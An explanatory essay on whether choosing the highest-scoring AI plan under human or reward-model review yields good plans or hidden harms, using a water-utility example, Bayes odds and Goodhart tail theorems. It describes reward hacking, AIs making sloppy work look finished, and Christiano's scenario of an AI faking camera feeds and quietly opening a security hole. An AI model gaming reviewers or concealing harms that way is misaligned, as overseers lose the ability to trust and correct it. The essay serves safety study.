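# Does Searching for the Most-Approved Plan Find Good Plans or Well-Hidden Harms?

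## The question and the terms it needs

Selection by approval is a way to get useful work from an AI system when nobody can specify the right answer in advance. The system produces several candidate plans, a reviewer scores each one, and the people in charge carry out the plan with the highest score. The method relies on people and AI models being able to tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. Lambert (2025) gives this as a core intuition behind the practice in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human ratings. The weakness is that a score records how good a plan looks to the reviewer, who often sees only a summary. Researchers disagree about whether the top-scoring plans will be mostly good or will include a large share whose harms the reviewer could not see.

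Suppose a town's water utility has to cut its yearly costs by 2 percent. An AI system drafts proposals, and the utility's board scores each one from a two-page summary that gives the projected saving, the risk of interruptions to supply, and the quality of the water as it leaves the treatment plant. Two proposals get nine out of ten. One replaces worn pumps and runs the new ones at night, when electricity is cheap. The other stops adding the chemical that keeps old pipes from corroding. Both save the 2 percent without interrupting supply, and under both the water leaving the plant meets every limit. But under the second plan, the water picks up lead from the pipes in the older streets, and the summary doesn't cover water quality at the tap. The board read carefully and scored consistently, and the information it had justified giving both plans the same score.

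### Plans, scores and hidden harms

A *plan* is any proposed course of action; in experiments it is whatever output a model puts forward for approval, such as an answer or a program. The *planner* is the AI system or process that produces the candidates. The *reviewer* is whoever scores them: a person, a person with AI help, or another model, which researchers call a *judge*. The reviewer's number or verdict is the *approval score*, and it depends on the plan only through what the reviewer sees of it. A plan's *true value* is how good its real consequences are by the standards of the people it should serve, whether or not anyone ever measures them. With $S(p)$ for the approval score of a plan $p$ and $V(p)$ for its true value, the arrangement carries out

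$$p^* = \arg\max_p S(p),$$

while the townspeople have to live with $V(p^*)$.

A *hidden-harm plan* scores well because the reviewer does not see a serious harm it would cause. The term excludes plans with obvious harms, which score low and drop out, as they should. It also excludes a plan that a board approves after reading about the lead and deciding the saving is worth it. That board has judged badly, but it knew about the harm. *Concealment* is anything that keeps a harm out of the reviewer's view, whether by omission, complexity or false evidence, and whatever the motive. In the water example, the concealment is a line missing from a form that the board may have designed itself.

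*Selection* is the step that keeps the top scorer and discards the rest. It can turn up hidden-harm plans even when nobody intends to deceive. For example, an engineer might collect every cost-saving measure in the trade literature for the board to score. Measures with visible harms score low and are discarded, but those whose harms don't appear in the summary lose no marks for them and remain alongside the good ones. The harms that survive are therefore mostly the kind that the summary cannot show.

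The basic worry arises even if a planner doesn't intend to mislead or want approval for its own sake, though intending to mislead could make matters worse and wanting approval brings its own problems. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that present systems often seem to "try" to make their outputs look good while the underlying work is sloppy or incomplete, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The essay's quotation marks around "try" are appropriate because training that rewarded finished-looking work could produce this behaviour whether or not the systems have anything that could be called an intention. The essay draws on its author's own experience with these systems, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

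### How developers use approval

The simplest use is *best-of-N sampling*. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as drawing $N$ independent responses to one prompt from a language model, scoring each with a *reward model*, and returning the response with the highest score. This doesn't change the planner. A larger $N$ raises the expected score, with diminishing returns, and every extra draw takes computing time.

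The reward model stands in for human reviewers, who could never score outputs in the quantities that training requires. It is a model that learns to predict human ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, describe the usual recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In an example from the survey, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources; the rater prefers the second. Developers then fit the reward model so that the gap between two rewards, $r_A$ and $r_B$, predicts how often people prefer response A to response B:

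$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted share who prefer A is 50 percent at a gap of 0, 73 percent at a gap of 1, and 88 percent at a gap of 2. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the gaps.

Raters who compare the two water summaries have no reason to prefer either plan, so they split evenly, and the formula's best fit gives both plans the same reward. The data don't reflect the hidden harm from the lead, so a reward model can predict its raters' choices perfectly and still rank the corrosion plan equal to the pump plan. Lambert similarly notes that in ordinary preference data, the response raters choose need not be correct, only better than the alternatives on the screen.

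Developers also use the reward model to change the planner. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), training makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Best-of-N searches a fixed set of candidates, whereas RL changes the planner so that its next batch contains more of the kinds of candidates that scored well. If some candidates scored well because of gaps in what the raters saw, training makes those kinds of candidates more common too.

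Practitioners know this. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", and Liu and colleagues warn that a model in training may exploit weaknesses of the reward model when it should be improving. The common remedy is to train for

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \tau \times \text{distance from the starting model},$$

where the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it had before RL, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the planner close to familiar behaviour. It limits how hard training can search for high scores, but it adds no information about harms that the raters missed.

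Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the search finds a plan that scores high but defeats the purpose of the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Christiano's account

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), made the worry about approval concrete by describing a design that he thought would be very capable and unsafe. He wanted a specific design so that he could work out how it would go wrong and look for a safer one that performed almost as well.

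The AI in his account sees the world through cameras and acts on it through motors. One component learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and score the futures they show, and another component learns to predict those scores. When the system runs, it searches for plans whose results would look good to the raters.

The problem arises when the predicting component models the world better than the raters understand it. Some plans then gain influence in ways that the system can compute but no rater would recognise, and with enough influence the system can control what the cameras record. A staged scene can look better than any future the system could really bring about, so the search selects a plan that stages one. Christiano expects this because what reaches a sensor is far less constrained than the state of the world. For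 example, whoever controls the feed can show a clean river today, even though cleaning the river would take years.

The raters could watch the actions as well as the videos, but that helps only while they can follow the actions. In a later version of the story, Christiano imagined an AI whose steps would each pass inspection. It changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that none of the humans understand, and then sends a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

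Christiano used this as a thought experiment. He was looking for training methods that hold up in the worst plausible case, so one coherent story of failure, however improbable, was enough for him to set a method aside. He thought this kind of reward hacking was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain and perhaps a long time off.

His story is also a worse case than the water utility. The corrosion plan only ties with the pump plan, because it hides its harm by leaving information out, and a board that drew lots between the two would choose well half the time. The staged scene beats every honest plan, because false evidence can show the raters more than reality would. How much a hidden harm threatens the method depends a good deal on which case is typical.

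### Two positions

Both sides of the dispute appear in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post on the web forum LessWrong about building AI systems that can do alignment research. Participants argue over whether human reviewers could tell good research proposals from bad ones.

On one view, searching for the most-approved plan mostly finds good plans, because being good is a common way to look good. The pump plan scores nine because it saves money, and the savings show up in the accounts without further effort by the planner. A bad plan needs either a gap in what the reviewer sees or faked evidence to reach the same score. One participant concedes that fooling a reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. When it is long and similarly informed critics are pointing out flaws, he thinks "it rapidly becomes easier to just do good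 work", though this depends on the kind of work. He sees a massive gap between recognising a good result and producing one in mathematics, physics and computer science, while alignment research seems to him a middling case.

Another participant objects that searching for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer automatically favours bad proposals that fool the reviewer, because the search selects only for looking good. There are many more ways to write a disguised failure than a good proposal, since a disguised failure has to satisfy the reviewer but doesn't have to work. He doesn't expect a cleverer reviewer to avoid this problem unless that reviewer is nearly perfect. His opponent finds that claim obviously wrong, and they agree that it is the crux of their disagreement.

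Neither view requires reviewers to be infallible. One participant who is fairly optimistic about AI-assisted review still doubts that people would accept no bad plans at all. He adds that one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Rejecting a good plan wastes some computing time, since the planner can write more, but accepting a bad one may put it into effect. The useful measure is therefore how many of the approved plans are bad, not the reviewer's overall accuracy.

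### What decides between them

Which view is right in a given case depends on three factors: how common hidden harms are among high-scoring plans, how closely the score tracks true value at the top of the scale, and whether hiding a harm has any downside for the planner.

How common such plans are among the high scorers depends partly on their *base rate*, which is their share of the candidates before any selection by score. If the utility's planner drafts hundreds of sound repairs for every plan that tampers with the pipes, the board will probably do well even with its defective summary. But if the planner tends to find savings in things the summary doesn't cover, careful reading will not help the board. The next section gives the calculation.

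The score needs to track value most closely among the top-scoring plans, because the winner comes from there. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but also shows that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. With best-of-N, then, any loss from an imperfect score must come from ranking errors. A score can separate mediocre plans from decent ones very well and still be nearly useless for choosing among plans that all look excellent, and the result of a longer search depends more on that second choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a common trend from earlier work on best-of-N that fits this account, in which performance first rises and then falls as $N$ grows.

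How hard it is to hide a harm depends on what the reviewer looks at. The corrosion plan hid its harm without any effort because nobody had asked about water at the tap. Once the summary includes tap readings, the same plan needs forged results from several thousand kitchens, or a sampling scheme that skips the older streets. If that effort worsens something the board can see, such as the saving or agreement with the health department's records, the pump plan gets the higher rating. The corrosion plan gets it if the forgery takes little effort, or if control over the evidence yields a better picture than honest work could, as in Christiano's story.

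## What selecting for high approval does to the mix of plans

Suppose the utility's planner drafts 10,000 proposals, and one in a hundred hides a harm. The chance that the top-scoring proposal hides a harm can be lower than one in a hundred, the same, or many times higher, depending on how the scores of proposals with hidden harms compare with the scores of good ones.

### The odds rule

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the number of hidden-harm plans for each good one. A share of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. Among the plans that get a particular score,

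$$\text{odds at that score} = \text{base odds} \times \frac{\text{how often hidden-harm plans get that score}}{\text{how often good plans get that score}}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, written in odds. Counting plans gives the same answer. The pile holds 100 hidden-harm plans and 9,900 good ones. If 2 percent of each kind score nine out of ten, then 2 hidden-harm plans and 198 good ones get a nine, and the odds are still 1 to 99. If 6 percent of the hidden-harm plans get a nine instead, there are 6 of them and still 198 good ones, so the hidden-harm share of plans with a nine rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

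Hiding a harm therefore doesn't by itself raise the share. The corrosion plan is as likely to get a high score as the pump plan, and plans with equal chances are selected in proportion to their numbers. The share rises only if hidden-harm plans are more likely than good ones to get the top scores. They might have a *score advantage*, which is how much higher they tend to score than good plans from the same planner. (The advantage is negative if hiding a harm lowers the score, so its size depends on what the planner has to give up to hide one.) Or their scores might be more spread out, which puts more of them at the extremes.

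If half of the drafts are visibly bad, discarding them doubles the share of hidden-harm plans from 1 to 2 percent, but the number of hidden-harm plans per good plan stays the same. The examples below leave out visibly bad plans.

Some reviewers approve or reject a plan instead of giving it a score. The multiplier is then the share of bad plans that the reviewer approves, called the *false-positive rate*, divided by the share of good plans that the reviewer approves. A reviewer who approves 10 percent of bad plans and 90 percent of good ones divides the odds that a plan is bad by nine. If 20 percent of a planner's output is bad, about 2.7 percent of the approved plans are bad. If 80 percent of its output is bad, about 31 percent of the approved plans are bad, even though the reviewer's error rates are the same.

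### What happens at high scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. In the paper's main example, each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with its own mean and spread (standard deviation). The same set-up works for good plans and hidden-harm plans.

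Suppose the good plans' scores have mean 0 and spread 1, the base rate of hidden harms is 1 percent, and the chosen plan scores 4. Only about one good plan in 30,000 scores that high. The odds rule then gives the chance that the chosen plan hides a harm.

| Scores of hidden-harm plans | Multiplier on the odds at a score of 4 | Share of hidden-harm plans at that score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, spread 1 (same as good plans) | 1 | 1% |
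| Mean +0.5, spread 1 | 6.5 | about 6% |
| Mean −0.5, spread 1 | 0.12 | about 0.12% |
| Mean 0, spread 1.5 | 57 | about 36% |

When the spreads are equal, the multiplier for a score advantage $d$ at a score $s$ is the ratio of the heights of two bell curves:

$$\frac{e^{-(s-d)^2/2}}{e^{-s^2/2}} = e^{\,ds - d^2/2}.$$

With an advantage of 0.5, each extra point of score multiplies the odds that a plan hides a harm by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The share of plans that hide a harm is about 1.5 percent among ordinary plans with a score of 1, but rises to about 33 percent at a score of 8. A disadvantage compounds in the same way, so if hiding a harm lowers a plan's score by even half a point, a harder search makes the result safer.

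Searching over drafts would not find a plan that scores 8, because only about one good plan in $10^{15}$ scores that high. Training might produce one, since it changes what the planner produces. The exact solution of the penalised training problem from the last section multiplies each plan's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. This makes high scores more common without changing the mix of plans at any given score, so the odds rule still applies, although real RL only approximates this solution.

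The last row of the table shows how much a wider spread of scores can matter even when the average is no higher. A planner might produce this pattern if it forged evidence sometimes clumsily and sometimes brilliantly. Selection would remove the clumsy forgeries, which score worse than honest work, and leave the brilliant ones among the highest-scoring plans.

### Why a small share can still be too large

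In the second row, about 94 percent of plans with a score of 4 are good. Whether that is good enough depends on what the other 6 percent do. Suppose a good plan is worth +1 and a harmful one −100. The expected value of carrying out the chosen plan, meaning the average result over many such choices, is

$$(1 - \text{share}) \times 1 \;-\; \text{share} \times 100.$$

With no score advantage, this comes to about −0.01, a slight net loss. With an advantage of +0.5 it comes to about −5.2, and with a disadvantage of the same size, about +0.88. The break-even share is 1 in 101. If the harm were 2 instead of 100, the result with a +0.5 advantage would be a comfortable gain.

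Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to use the method, because they have different harms in mind. Even if top-scoring plans are "mostly good," carrying them out may not be safe.

### Small searches and large ones

A group of plans can score lower on average and still supply most of the highest-scoring plans. Suppose hidden-harm plans make up 1 percent of all plans and score one point lower than good ones on average, but their scores have a spread of 1.5. Their share at each score is then as follows.

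| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hidden-harm plans | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 7% | 38% |

A board that searched a hundred drafts would typically see a best score of about 2.5. Hidden harms would be no more common at that score than among drafts in general, so the board might conclude that its scoring works, even though the same scoring would fail in a search of millions of drafts.

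Yano and colleagues derive where the turn comes. The best score among $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly the mean plus the spread times $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Setting the two groups' best scores equal gives

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and spread for correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those for wrong ones. If wrong answers score one point lower on average and have a spread of 1.25 against 1, the turn comes at about 3,000 draws. If their spread is 1.5, it comes at about 7. The formula leaves out how common each group is. With the shares put in, the same approximation moves the second turn from about 7 draws to a few hundred thousand when wrong answers make up only 1 percent. A low base rate thus allows a much longer search before trouble starts, but it doesn't change which group wins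 in the end.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had a higher average score, and wrong answers often had a wider spread. When both hold, best-of-N first improves and then gets worse as N grows. The problems had checkable answers, so the wrong answers are only stand-ins for hidden harms.

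They also propose a rule for stopping the search early. It fits two bell curves to the scores without knowing which answers are right, and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers. On data where searching longer made results worse, the rule beat plain best-of-N. The rule would not flag hidden-harm plans with a positive score advantage, because it would classify them as good.

### Value plus error

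The two-group model gives every good plan the same value, which leaves out the reason for searching at all, namely that some good plans are better than others. A second model lets value vary continuously and writes the approval score as

$$S = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the plan's true value and $X$ is the reviewer's error, positive when the reviewer overrates the plan. A plan can get a very high score by being very good or by being badly overrated. Which explanation is likelier depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how fast large errors become rare.

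Suppose one plan is worth 1, another is worth 0, and a plan must score at least 10 to win. The better plan needs an error of at least 9, and the worse one needs an error of at least 10. The next table shows how many times more likely the better plan is to reach 10 under three kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Better plan's edge when the bar is 10 | Edge when the bar is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread 1 | about 15,000 times | more than $10^{43}$ times |
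| Exponential: chance of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$ | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Power law: chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$ | 1.4 times | 1.03 times |

When errors are normally distributed, each further unit of error is less likely than the last, so a plan with more real value is far more likely to pass a high approval threshold. When errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so an extra unit of real value barely improves a plan's chance of passing a high threshold.

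Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every positive $a$, and light-tailed otherwise. Two of their results describe how the average value of plans scoring at least $t$ changes as $t$ rises, if the error is independent of the value.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy tails. It assumes that value has a finite average, that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, and that the tail of the value is thinner than the tail of the error by more than a factor of $t$. Then

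$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid S \ge t] = E[V].$$

The plans that clear an extreme bar are no better on average than plans picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails, meaning that the chance of exceeding $t+1$ divided by the chance of exceeding $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. With such errors, if value has a finite average and no upper limit, the average value of the plans that clear the bar grows without limit as the bar rises.

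Both results come from the same expression. Among plans that score at least $t$, the relative weight on a value $v$ is

$$f_V(v) \times P(X > t - v),$$

that is, how common the value is, times the chance that the error makes up the difference. With a heavy-tailed error and a large $t$, the second factor is nearly the same for every ordinary $v$, so the mix of values stays as it was before selection. The rest of the proof shows that extreme values can't upset this. A very bad plan needs an even larger error. A fairly large value combined with a fairly large error requires two rare events where one would do. A plan that clears the bar on value alone is rarer still, because the tail of the value is so much thinner.

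When the error has a very light tail, the argument works for any level $c$. A plan worth less than $c$ needs an error above $t-c$ to clear the bar, while a plan worth more than $c+1$ can clear it with an error one unit smaller. As $t$ grows, errors above $t-c$ become vanishingly rare compared with errors above $t-c-1$, so almost all the plans that clear the bar are worth more than $c$. Since this holds for every $c$, the average value of those plans grows without limit.

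Exponential errors are light-tailed by the definition but fail the condition of Theorem 6, because each extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor. With such errors, the average value rises to a plateau. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the matching results for best-of-N when value has an upper limit. The winner's expected value keeps rising towards that limit with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors (exponential on both sides), and eventually returns to the average of the original candidates with heavy-tailed errors.

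The tail also determines whether the penalty developers use in RL to keep a model close to its starting point gives any protection. Kwa and colleagues show that under heavy-tailed errors, a planner can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and producing nothing more valuable. It does this by rarely producing plans that are greatly overrated. To raise its average score by about $c$, it must score above some huge $t$ only a fraction $c/t$ of the time. This adds a distance of roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of how rare such scores were before, and with a heavy tail that product shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

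Best-of-N is less exposed to this problem, because choosing among $n$ candidates makes any plan at most $n$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the reward from best-of-N grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, and concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem.

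Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of real reward models' score distributions. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each of two open models, and used the larger model to score 16,000 strings from a chat model. Scores were roughly normal for the chat model's strings, which were the more realistic test, and for the random strings under the smaller model. The distribution for random strings under the larger model was ambiguous. A directed search for high-scoring strings found no extreme scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which are favorable under Theorem 6, but that theorem also requires the error to be independent of the value.

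### Why the error depends on the value

Hidden harms break that requirement by definition. Suppose that, on the board's ten-point scale, the pump plan is worth 9 and the corrosion plan is worth −100. Both score 9, so the error is 0 for the pump plan and 109 for the corrosion plan. Large positive errors occur exactly where the value is very low, because a high score on a very harmful plan is a large positive error.

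Once errors depend on value, thin tails no longer guarantee anything. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value follows a normal distribution with spread 1. Plans worth between −1 and 1 get a normal error with spread 2, and all other plans get an exact score. The error averages zero at every level of value, and its tail is light. Yet the plans that clear a very high bar come almost entirely from the middling group, since luck can carry a middling plan further than honest scoring carries an excellent one. Their value can't rise much above 1 however high the bar goes. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. The weights given earlier put it at 1, because within the middling group the better plans still need less luck.)

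Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose spread varies with value. As the search grows, the winner's expected value approaches the value with the widest errors. If the worst plans have the widest errors, a long search selects the worst plans. This happens because, as in the two-group example, a difference in value changes the log odds in proportion to $s$ at a high score $s$, but a difference in spread changes them in proportion to $s^2$. In one of their simulated settings where longer search made results worse, the score still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so it could have passed a check on ordinary pairs of plans.

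*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a more extreme case, in which the expected value of the top scorers goes to minus infinity even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value. Only the tail of the error distribution differs, getting slightly thicker as plans get worse. An auditor who measured the average error and its variance for both good and bad plans would find nothing wrong.

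El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a toy recommendation algorithm. Its developers choose a setting by testing it on a model of the user that underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape the user's tastes. Across the 100,000 settings tried, the test score and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best test score had a true value of 986, while the best available setting had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top-scoring candidate can be far worse than the best one even when scores correlate well with true value across all candidates.

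They also introduce a distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further becomes useless, and a strong one, under which it becomes harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to dependent errors and formally defines four outcomes.

| Outcome | Expected value of top scorers as the bar rises | Correlation between score and value among top scorers |
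|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Fades to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The two papers use the labels slightly differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count a case as strong when value rises and then falls back towards the average, because score and value are negatively correlated on the way down. Under the 2025 definitions that case is only weak, because value falls towards the average rather than the minimum.

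Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when value and error are jointly normal, dependence leaves the outcome benign as long as value varies more than error does. The condition matters a good deal for hidden harms. With averages of zero, the expected value of a plan that scores $s$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)} \times s.$$

The covariance measures how value and error move together, and it is negative if reviewers overrate bad plans. Suppose value has a spread of 1, error has a spread of 2, and their correlation is −0.8. The covariance is then −1.6, the fraction is −0.6/1.8, and each extra point of score lowers the expected value by a third of a point. A plan that scores 6 is worth −2 on average. This happens because the errors vary more than the values and tend to be in the opposite direction, and it doesn't require a heavy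 tail.

For heavy-tailed errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the expected value falls to its minimum. Because of how value and error depend on each other in this case, a thinner error tail makes the expected value fall faster, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from results like these that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimization. The outcome is good only if the error has a thinner tail than the value. Because nobody can write down the true value of what such systems do, nobody can check this condition or locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimize.

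It is hard to dispute that the tail of the error distribution is unknown. But that doesn't make a heavy tail likely, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Their measurement doesn't rule one out either, because it covered scores, not errors. To measure the errors on plans with hidden harms, researchers would need to know which harms the reviewers missed.

### Scores with a ceiling

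Real scores often have a maximum, such as ten out of ten or "approve". A maximum rules out the heavy-tailed reward that Kwa and colleagues worry about. They list capping the reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that a cap can also cause harm. A trading system whose reward ignores profits and losses beyond some size has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

Capping the score doesn't cap how much a plan can be overrated. If no plan can score above 10, a plan worth 9 can be overrated by at most 1 point, but a plan worth −100 can be overrated by up to 110. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when the score has no long upper tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the value. The danger then depends mainly on how bad the worst candidates are and how many there are. They call this discussion speculative because their theorems assume independent errors,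 and a capped score makes independence implausible.

The ceiling limits how far selection can raise the share of hidden-harm plans. Suppose one good plan in ten gets full marks. Even if every hidden-harm plan gets full marks too, the multiplier in the odds rule is only 10, which raises a base rate of 1 percent to about 9 percent. Drafting more plans doesn't raise it further, since extra drafts can only tie with those that already have full marks. Without a ceiling, the multiplier can grow as long as the search continues. But the ceiling also keeps the board from telling good plans from excellent ones, and a share of 9 percent is still far too high when the harm is −100.

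### The overoptimization curve

Much of this theory is meant to explain a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023. In their experiment, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people, so they could measure the true reward exactly while optimizing an imperfect proxy for it. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold reward rose in proportion to the square root of the planner's distance from its starting model and then declined, while the proxy reward kept rising. For best-of-N, this distance grows roughly as $\log n$, so going from 100 drafts to 10,000 about doubles it. Even while the gold reward is still rising, that increases the gain by only about half.

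Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* mentions a rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization persists across RLHF, these direct methods and selection among finished outputs. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but the gains shrink with each round.

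The decline is puzzling if reward models have light tails, because light tails and independent errors should together prevent it. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value is the likely explanation. They also say that the reward models in the 2023 experiment may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

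An imperfect score doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found four possible patterns as search increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

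On real tasks, decline seems uncommon in short searches. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of checkable task, with 32 candidate answers per question. In 59 of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was about 6 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, selecting from any number of candidates did worse than picking an answer at random, by 8 to 17 points at 32 candidates.

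This looks more favourable than the wide spreads Yano and colleagues found among wrong answers, probably partly because of the size of the search. Gui and colleagues prove that results from a pool of a given size can't certify a longer search. For example, a flaw that affects only the top-scoring thousandth of plans will affect the winning plan in about 3 percent of searches over 32 drafts, and in nearly every search over 10,000.

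## The argument from counting plans, and the replies to it

The calculations so far started from an assumed base rate, such as one hidden-harm plan in a hundred. Nobody knows the real rate for the ambitious plans that people most want help with. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the participant who thinks disguised failures far outnumber good proposals gives an argument for that view. If that argument is correct, there is no need to measure the rate, because almost every plan that a reviewer would approve is bad.

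### The argument

Of all the possible ten-page documents that a particular reviewer would consider good proposals, only some really are good, because being good is a further condition beyond looking good. The participant's rule of thumb is that in a space with very many dimensions, adding any condition that isn't simple shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. The space of ten-page documents has very many dimensions because each document has thousands of words, and each word can vary. By this rule, the good proposals are an exponentially small share of the ones that look good. He thinks giving the reviewer an assistant makes little difference.

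Another comment expresses this in *bits*, where one bit of selection halves the number of candidates. Its example uses all strings of 10,000 binary digits, with numbers made up for illustration.

| Kind of string | How many | Bits of selection needed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | $2^{10000}$ | |
| Coherent English | $2^{1000}$ | 9,000 |
| Proposal that looks promising to a reviewer | $2^{200}$ | 800 |
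| Correct proposal | $2^{100}$ | 100 |

Only one promising proposal in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, is correct, so a planner that picked uniformly at random among the promising ones would practically never find a correct one. Finding one takes another 100 bits of selection towards truth, and the comment's main claim is that more selection for appearance can't supply them. Under the odds rule, if correct and incorrect proposals score alike, the multiplier stays at 1 however long the search runs. The comment allows that the 100 bits could plausibly come from somewhere else.

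Fewer proposals would look promising after a more thorough review. When someone asked whether all $2^{200}$ would survive a week of study by a top researcher, the answer was another set of guesses: perhaps $2^{300}$ proposals would pass the quick checks used in training, $2^{250}$ would survive a day of expert thought, $2^{200}$ a month, and $2^{150}$ five years. After five years, 50 bits would still be missing, and one surviving proposal in $10^{15}$ would be correct.

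### From counts to chances

The number of documents of each kind gives the chance of getting a good one only if the planner is equally likely to write any of them. For other planners, the odds that an approved plan is good are

$$\frac{\text{number of good plans}}{\text{number of bad plans}} \times \frac{\text{average chance of writing a given good plan}}{\text{average chance of writing a given bad plan}},$$

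where both fractions cover only plans that the reviewer would approve. The counting argument estimates the left-hand fraction and takes the right-hand one, the planner's preference for good plans, to be 1.

With the numbers in the table, a planner would need a preference of about $2^{100}$ to have an even chance of being right. Ordinary language models have much stronger preferences. Coherent English makes up one string in $2^{9000}$, so a model that writes coherent English 99 percent of the time must favour the average coherent string over the average incoherent one by a factor of more than $2^{9000}$. It learned that preference from text that people wrote. If the text had also been mostly correct, the model could have learned the additional factor of $2^{100}$ in the same way.

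Suppose a proposal to the water board involves ten technical choices, each with one sound option and three unsound ones that look just as good in the summary. Then $4^{10}$ proposals, about a million, look good, and only one of them is sound throughout. But a planner that has learned from the records of competent, honest engineers won't choose evenly among the options. If it takes the sound option 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of its proposals are sound throughout. With fifty choices, $4^{50}$ (or $2^{100}$) proposals look good, so the sound proposal is as rare among them as a correct one is in the version with bits.

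| Chance of the sound option at each choice | Proposals sound throughout, ten choices | Fifty choices |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (drawing evenly) | 1 in a million | 1 in $10^{30}$ |
| 80% | 11% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Only the first row depends on how many unsound options there are. If each choice had a thousand unsound options, the count would look far worse, but a planner that was right 95 percent of the time would do as well as before.

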